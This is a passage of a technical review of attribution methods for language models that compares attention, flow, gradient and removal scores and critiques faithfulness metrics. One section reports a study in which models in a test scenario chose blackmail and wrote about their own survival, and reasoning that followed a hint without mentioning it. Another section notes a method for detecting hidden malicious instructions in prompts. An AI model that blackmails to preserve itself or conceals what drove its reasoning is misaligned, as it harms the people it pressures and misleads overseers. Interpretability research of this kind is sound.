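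This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that a single best route predicted the effects of replacing tokens much better than a sum over all routes. But Jin and colleagues traced attention weights through the layers to a one-word answer, while Yuan and colleagues traced contributions through the words the model had written and explained the entire response, and a picture can support many of those words separately. Summing could still favour early tokens in the second case, because the number of possible routes between two tokens doubles with each additional token between them.

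### Wrong answers from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system adds passages to the prompt, but the model can still answer wrongly when the right passage is among them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution graphs of the kind described earlier, with frozen attention weights, for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three sets of multi-step questions. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central node.

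A classifier trained on these graphs judged whether an answer was correct with 11.53% higher accuracy, on average, than the model did when asked for a yes or no. The classifier was trained on 500 labelled examples per dataset, while the model was given none. Path length and density also depend on the amount of text, so part of the contrast between correct and wrong answers could come from a difference in their length.

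In another set of 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, wrong answers showed weaker links within the question and stronger links from the question to parts of the answer that matched the passages. Guo and colleagues then altered the attention weights to counter this. In early layers they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5, and in later layers they strengthened the connection between the question and the generated text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, about 34 more correct answers. The result supports their diagnosis only weakly, because they compared the change with the unaltered model, not with other ways of reweighting attention.

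### Whether the model needed its written reasoning

Traced scores describe the text the model happened to write. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from asking what the model would have written otherwise. The difference also affects the deletion tests, because both Liang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues keep the response fixed while they mask the prompt. If we mask the football paragraph but keep the sentence with the three distances, the model can still answer 21. The probability of that sentence drops sharply, so a score for the whole response reflects this drop, but a score for the answer alone may not.

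High relevance passing through a generated sentence also doesn't show that the model needed to write it. *MicroLens* (2026) describes an example in which Gemma-3-4B is asked a question whose answer is Canberra. A method that reads words off internal vectors already ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning. As with any decodable information, the model may not have used it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning itself and found that it often reaches a point after which further steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

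*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that when a problem requires enough strictly sequential steps, a Transformer's accuracy depends entirely on the content of the text it generates.

Researchers can measure a reasoning step's effect by letting the model continue many times with and without it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this with 50 continuations at each step. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. For a small Qwen3 model, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. A logically necessary step can also have no measured effect, because the model would have written something equivalent without it.

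### What a link between two sentences carries

Even if a graph shows a strong link from a sentence of reasoning to the answer, the sentence's meaning may not have affected the answer. The link could come from the full stop and carry information from earlier text. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found the largest scores mostly on spaces, punctuation and words from the question, and few on words such as "Analyze" that seem to mark a reasoning step.

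In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's stated reasons have the effect they appear to have. In a scenario where models resort to blackmail, some models wrote about their own survival. Because a model often repeats a deleted idea later, the researchers regenerated the text until it no longer mentioned survival. This barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, whereas sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

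Reasoning can also carry information without stating it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. For 40 questions, they took reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved its opening sentences to a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Any reasoning that leads to an answer would make the model more likely to give that answer, so this result alone does not isolate the hint's effect. But the hint also changed how the model reasoned, as the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, 30% less often when the hint was present.

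## Whether removal should be the standard for attention and flow scores

Most tests of attention and flow scores delete, mask or replace tokens and check whether the high-scoring ones change the output most. The argument for this practice is that a token is relevant if it affects the output, and the way to find out whether it does is to intervene. On this view, removal is a direct intervention, and any other score is at best an estimate of its effect that takes less computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this argument for their attention-based method, which they built to predict the effects of removal.

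Removal also makes a score easy to check. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out that the citations a language model writes are hard to validate, whereas anyone can take a sentence out of a prompt and see whether the response changes. Removal can identify sentences that caused a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but removing the misread sentence should still make the model less likely to produce it.

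### "Not good"

The argument assumes that a word has a single effect that a score can estimate. Suppose a sentiment model's payoff is 0 for an empty text, 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −1 and "not" a score of −2. The Shapley value averages what each word adds over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" adds 1 if added first and −1 if added second, so it gets 0. "Not" adds 0 if added first and −2 if added second, so it gets −1.

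The model used both words, since neither alone would have produced a negative verdict. A Shapley value of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored "good". The null player condition gives a zero to every word that never affects the output, but a word that always affects it can also get a zero if its effects cancel in the average.

A different pair of scores would not solve the problem either. If adding up the scores of the words present is to put the four payoffs in the right order, the score for "good" must be positive, because adding the word to an empty text raises the payoff, and also negative, because adding it to "not" lowers the payoff. No single number can represent the effect of removing "good" in both contexts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removal tests usually rely on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg,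 who spelled out this assumption, say they do not necessarily endorse it.

### A word that is read and then cancelled

Relevance can also mean that the network used an input, even if the input had no net effect on the output. Suppose a review quotes a critic who called a film "superb", and the reviewer disagrees. In layer 5, the last position puts an attention weight of 0.9 on "superb", which adds 3 to the evidence for a positive verdict. In layer 9, a block responds to the word "critic" and cancels this contribution. If nothing else in the review affects the verdict, deleting "superb" doesn't change the output, so its leave-one-out score is 0.

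A removal score of 0 is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the verdict depended on "superb" being there, but it is little use to a developer who wants to know what the model did with the word. The Shapley value is more informative here. "Superb" adds 3 when "critic" is missing and 0 when it is present, so it gets the average, 1.5, and "critic" gets −1.5. But if the block cancelled "superb" in every text, the Shapley value of "superb" would also be 0.

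An intervention inside the network could still reveal what happened. Switching off the block in layer 9 would raise the evidence by 3, and this rise would disappear if we also deleted "superb". So even if effects have to be found by intervention, removing input tokens is not the only way to intervene.

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and gradients measure how a word affects the output, while attention weights, rollout, attention flow and traced contributions concern what information the model takes from the word as it produces that output.

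Removal is the right standard for a claim about what would happen if a word were missing, which is probably what most people have in mind when they look at highlighted text. A removal test can't refute the claim that a model processed a word and then discarded the information.

### How deletion tests can mislead

Removal tests also have technical problems, even when the effect of absence is what we want to know. Two common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring tokens. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives them as

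$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A good score should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the top tokens hurts the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone preserve it. Both depend on how many tokens go into $r$, and the best number is often not obvious, so researchers usually average over several. With long inputs, they also remove tokens in batches. Yuan and colleagues use at most 20 batches, so they run the model at most 21 times.

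Yuan and colleagues, like Walker and Ewetz, order the tokens by the absolute value of their scores. This can penalize a method for being right. If a method gives a large negative score to a word that counted strongly against the answer, the test deletes that word early. The answer then becomes more likely, which worsens the method's result, so a method that wrongly scored the word zero would do better.

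Some comparisons also favour removal methods by construction. One measure in *ContextCite* is the drop in the response's log-probability after deleting the highest-scoring sentences. When only one sentence is deleted, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it picks the sentence whose deletion causes the largest drop. Its success on this measure is therefore not evidence that removal is the right standard.

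The results of these tests also depend heavily on how text is removed. *ICE* (2026) reports differences of up to 44 percentage points between ways of removing or replacing text. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the scores were "anti-faithful" compared with randomised baselines. Filling the gaps with retrieved text leaves the input less strange than deletion does, but the new words may preserve part of the signal and make a good score look worse. Jin and colleagues tested RIFT by replacing items with others of the same kind, which also keeps a prompt natural but only works when one letter or key can take another's place.

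*From Plausible to Actionable* adds two problems specific to language models. The first is that unnatural text can cause unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. The second is that a model may already know the answer from training, and so give the same answer when the relevant words are masked. The test then counts against a score that highlighted those words. As in the review with "superb" and "delightful", there are two sufficient sources, but here one is in the model's parameters, so deleting text cannot remove it.

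### Measures that favour keeping more text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which tokens a method selects, not on the scores it gives them. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed soft versions of both metrics that use all the scores and avoid masking entire tokens. Later researchers adapted the soft versions to text generation, but *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a serious fault in the adapted versions.

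In these versions, each token's score is the probability of keeping it, and the vectors of dropped tokens become zero. Soft sufficiency is high if the output stays close to the original. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be removed. It is high if the output changes a lot. A method with larger scores therefore keeps more text in the first test and removes more in the second, which improves its results on both.

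On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Attention weights kept 17 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.052, while four gradient methods kept 18 to 21 words and reached at most 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

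$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

With this correction, attention weights from the last layer did about as well as plain gradients on sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, attention scored 0.493 and gradients 0.500 for one of the two models tested, and 0.461 and 0.467 for the other. Random scores were clearly worse, at 0.427 and 0.365. On comprehensiveness, gradients scored 0.878 and attention 0.768 for one model, but this lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, attention was slightly better, at 0.57 compared with 0.54. For the other model, attention scored 0.507, gradients 0.490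 and random scores 0.499.

Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. The test still relies on zero vectors, one of the removal methods that hurt accuracy most in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

Huang and Chan also distinguish between letting the model recompute its attention on the damaged text and keeping the attention weights from the intact text. If the weights stay fixed, the test mainly measures the content that each token passed on. This is closer to what attention and contribution scores describe, but the test would miss the word "shortest" in the earlier example, which affected the answer only by changing the attention weights.

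### Specifying what the test measures

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that relevance scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until one specifies the quantity to explain, what stays fixed, which output to explain, how the model generated it, and which features can receive relevance. A removal test should then change only those features, leave the fixed parts alone, and measure the specified quantity.

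Otherwise a score is easy to misread. If the scores for an invented fact in a summary fall mostly on the summary's preceding words, someone might conclude that the source document played no part, although it may have shaped those words. Nguyen used integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B to measure how relevance divides in 120 short question-answering prompts. The model's generated tokens received 29% of the relevance, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to an attention sink.

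When Nguyen excluded the generated tokens from receiving relevance, the relevance ranking of the prompt's tokens changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its probability gave a correlation of only 0.47, although the two quantities always rise together.

In theory, integrated gradients satisfy efficiency, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output, but here the typical error was 47 to 121% of that change, depending on the number of steps. Deleting tokens in order of their scores still lowered the output faster than deleting them in random orders for 91% of the generated tokens. The size of the error hardly predicted how well the ranking did. So a method can violate efficiency and still pass a removal test, though beating a random order is not a demanding standard.

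In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define a score as faithful if it predicts the effects of a chosen set of interventions within some tolerance and the model's training covered those interventions. Ordinary language models rarely meet the training condition. Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B meets it for masked tokens because it learned to generate text by reconstructing masked passages. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computation.

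This handles unfamiliar inputs more thoroughly than choosing a better replacement word would, but how a score is judged still depends on the chosen interventions. In the review with "superb" and "delightful", leave-one-out scores of zero correctly predict the effect of removing either word alone, but not of removing both. A model trained to fill in masked words may also still treat a mask as a hidden word rather than a missing one.

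### The case for saliency methods

Attention isn't necessarily a sensible way to estimate which words affected the output, even if that is the goal. Bastings and Filippova observe that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered to a prediction. The implied user is a model developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one. For this goal and user, they write, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention".

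They prefer saliency methods, which include gradient-based scores, layer-wise relevance propagation and the removal of single words. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes only one step, and by then the vectors may already hold information from other words. They find it ironic that researchers test attention against gradients, since those researchers could use the gradients instead. Attention takes less computation, but a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Their argument doesn't rule out studying what attention heads do, or using attention for other purposes. They cite a study in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

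Saliency methods also have problems, some of which Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. Huang and Chan's results suggest that plain gradients are not reliably better than raw attention in current decoders. The argument is also weaker against scores that combine attention with other information. A developer can measure how well each attention head predicts the effects of removal and use only the heads that predict them well.

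### Learning which heads to trust

ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores the sentences in a prompt by deleting some of them, without using attention. Each sentence has an even chance of being deleted, and the method records the probability of the original response given the sentences that remain. It repeats this, for example 32 times for a prompt with 98 sentences, and fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences were present. Each sentence's score is its coefficient in that model. Because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, the fit can use a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, which reduces the number of runs needed.

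A linear model can't represent an interaction like the one in "not good". A linear model fitted to the four payoffs in that example would give "good" a coefficient of 0, the same as its Shapley value. Interactions may be less of a problem between whole sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

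With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and average attention on three datasets. Average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so how well attention estimates the effect of removal depends on the model. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a prompt, ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

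In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same kind of removal data to train a method called AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head. The score of a token or sentence $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{\alpha}^{\ell h}_i$$

where $\bar{\alpha}^{\ell h}_i$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $i$, averaged over the generated tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's learned coefficient. The coefficients stay the same for every text. To learn them, the researchers took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, blocked all attention to a random half of the tokens. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response.

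Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes for each response, so AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 responses.

AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each response with 32 or more removal runs, and better than average attention or gradients. It did nearly as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on examples of the task. For the sentence that lists Rackers' kicks, its highlights resembled those from 256 removal runs, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The model also answered multi-step questions better when given only the passages AT2 selected as most relevant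 than when given the full prompt.

In AT2, attention weights with learned coefficients estimated the effects of removal better than gradients did, and with less computation per response. This undermines the claim that no argument for attention is possible. However, the gradient baseline measured only the size of the gradient, which Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity. The experiment did not include the methods they recommend for finding the words that mattered. AT2 also needs removal data for training, so attention becomes a reliable estimate only by relying on removal, the standard it is supposed to replace.

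Fixed coefficients also limit AT2. If later layers usually cancel what a head reads, AT2 can learn to ignore that head. But if they cancel it only in rare texts, such as the review that quotes a critic, the head keeps its coefficient and "superb" scores too high. The researchers add that AT2 does not capture interactions between tokens. They also point out that attention reflects all of a model's likely outputs, so a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 will probably attend to words relevant to both.

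### Combining attention, sensitivity and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine measures of both kinds in one score for each token:

$$a_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of an attention rollout that ends at the predicted token and accounts for the lengths of the transformed value vectors. $S_i$ uses second derivatives (the Hessian) to measure how quickly the gradient changes around the token, so it can detect some influence where the gradient is close to zero. $I_i$ is the change in the model's predicted distribution when the token is masked. In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

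Because the formula multiplies by $M_i$, a token scores high only if the rollout reaches it and the model is sensitive to it or needs it. A low score doesn't show which condition failed. The masking term covers one token at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss two words when either is enough for the prediction.

HETA had the best results on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On GPT-J, soft comprehensiveness averaged 9.78 for the full method, 4.31 without the attention term and 3.12 with that term alone. But Huang and Chan found that measures of this kind depend on how much text a method keeps, and Pramanik and colleagues did not control for that amount.

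The paper also introduces 2,000 prompts that place an irrelevant story before a science passage containing the answer. The score is the share of relevance on the answer's key words minus the share on the story. This difference can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so those figures must use some other scale. Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced tokens' internal contributions with those from a reference run. HETA's ranking matched the resulting changes in the output more closely than the rankings from rollout or gradients did.

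The method reportedly takes 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens, and 1,230 seconds for examples of 2,048 tokens. An approximation that splits long texts into overlapping windows and simplifies the Hessian reduces the 1,230 seconds to 580, with a small loss in quality. The 455-second figure works out to less than half a second per example, which seems too fast if the method masks each of the 512 tokens in a separate run of a 6-billion-parameter model.
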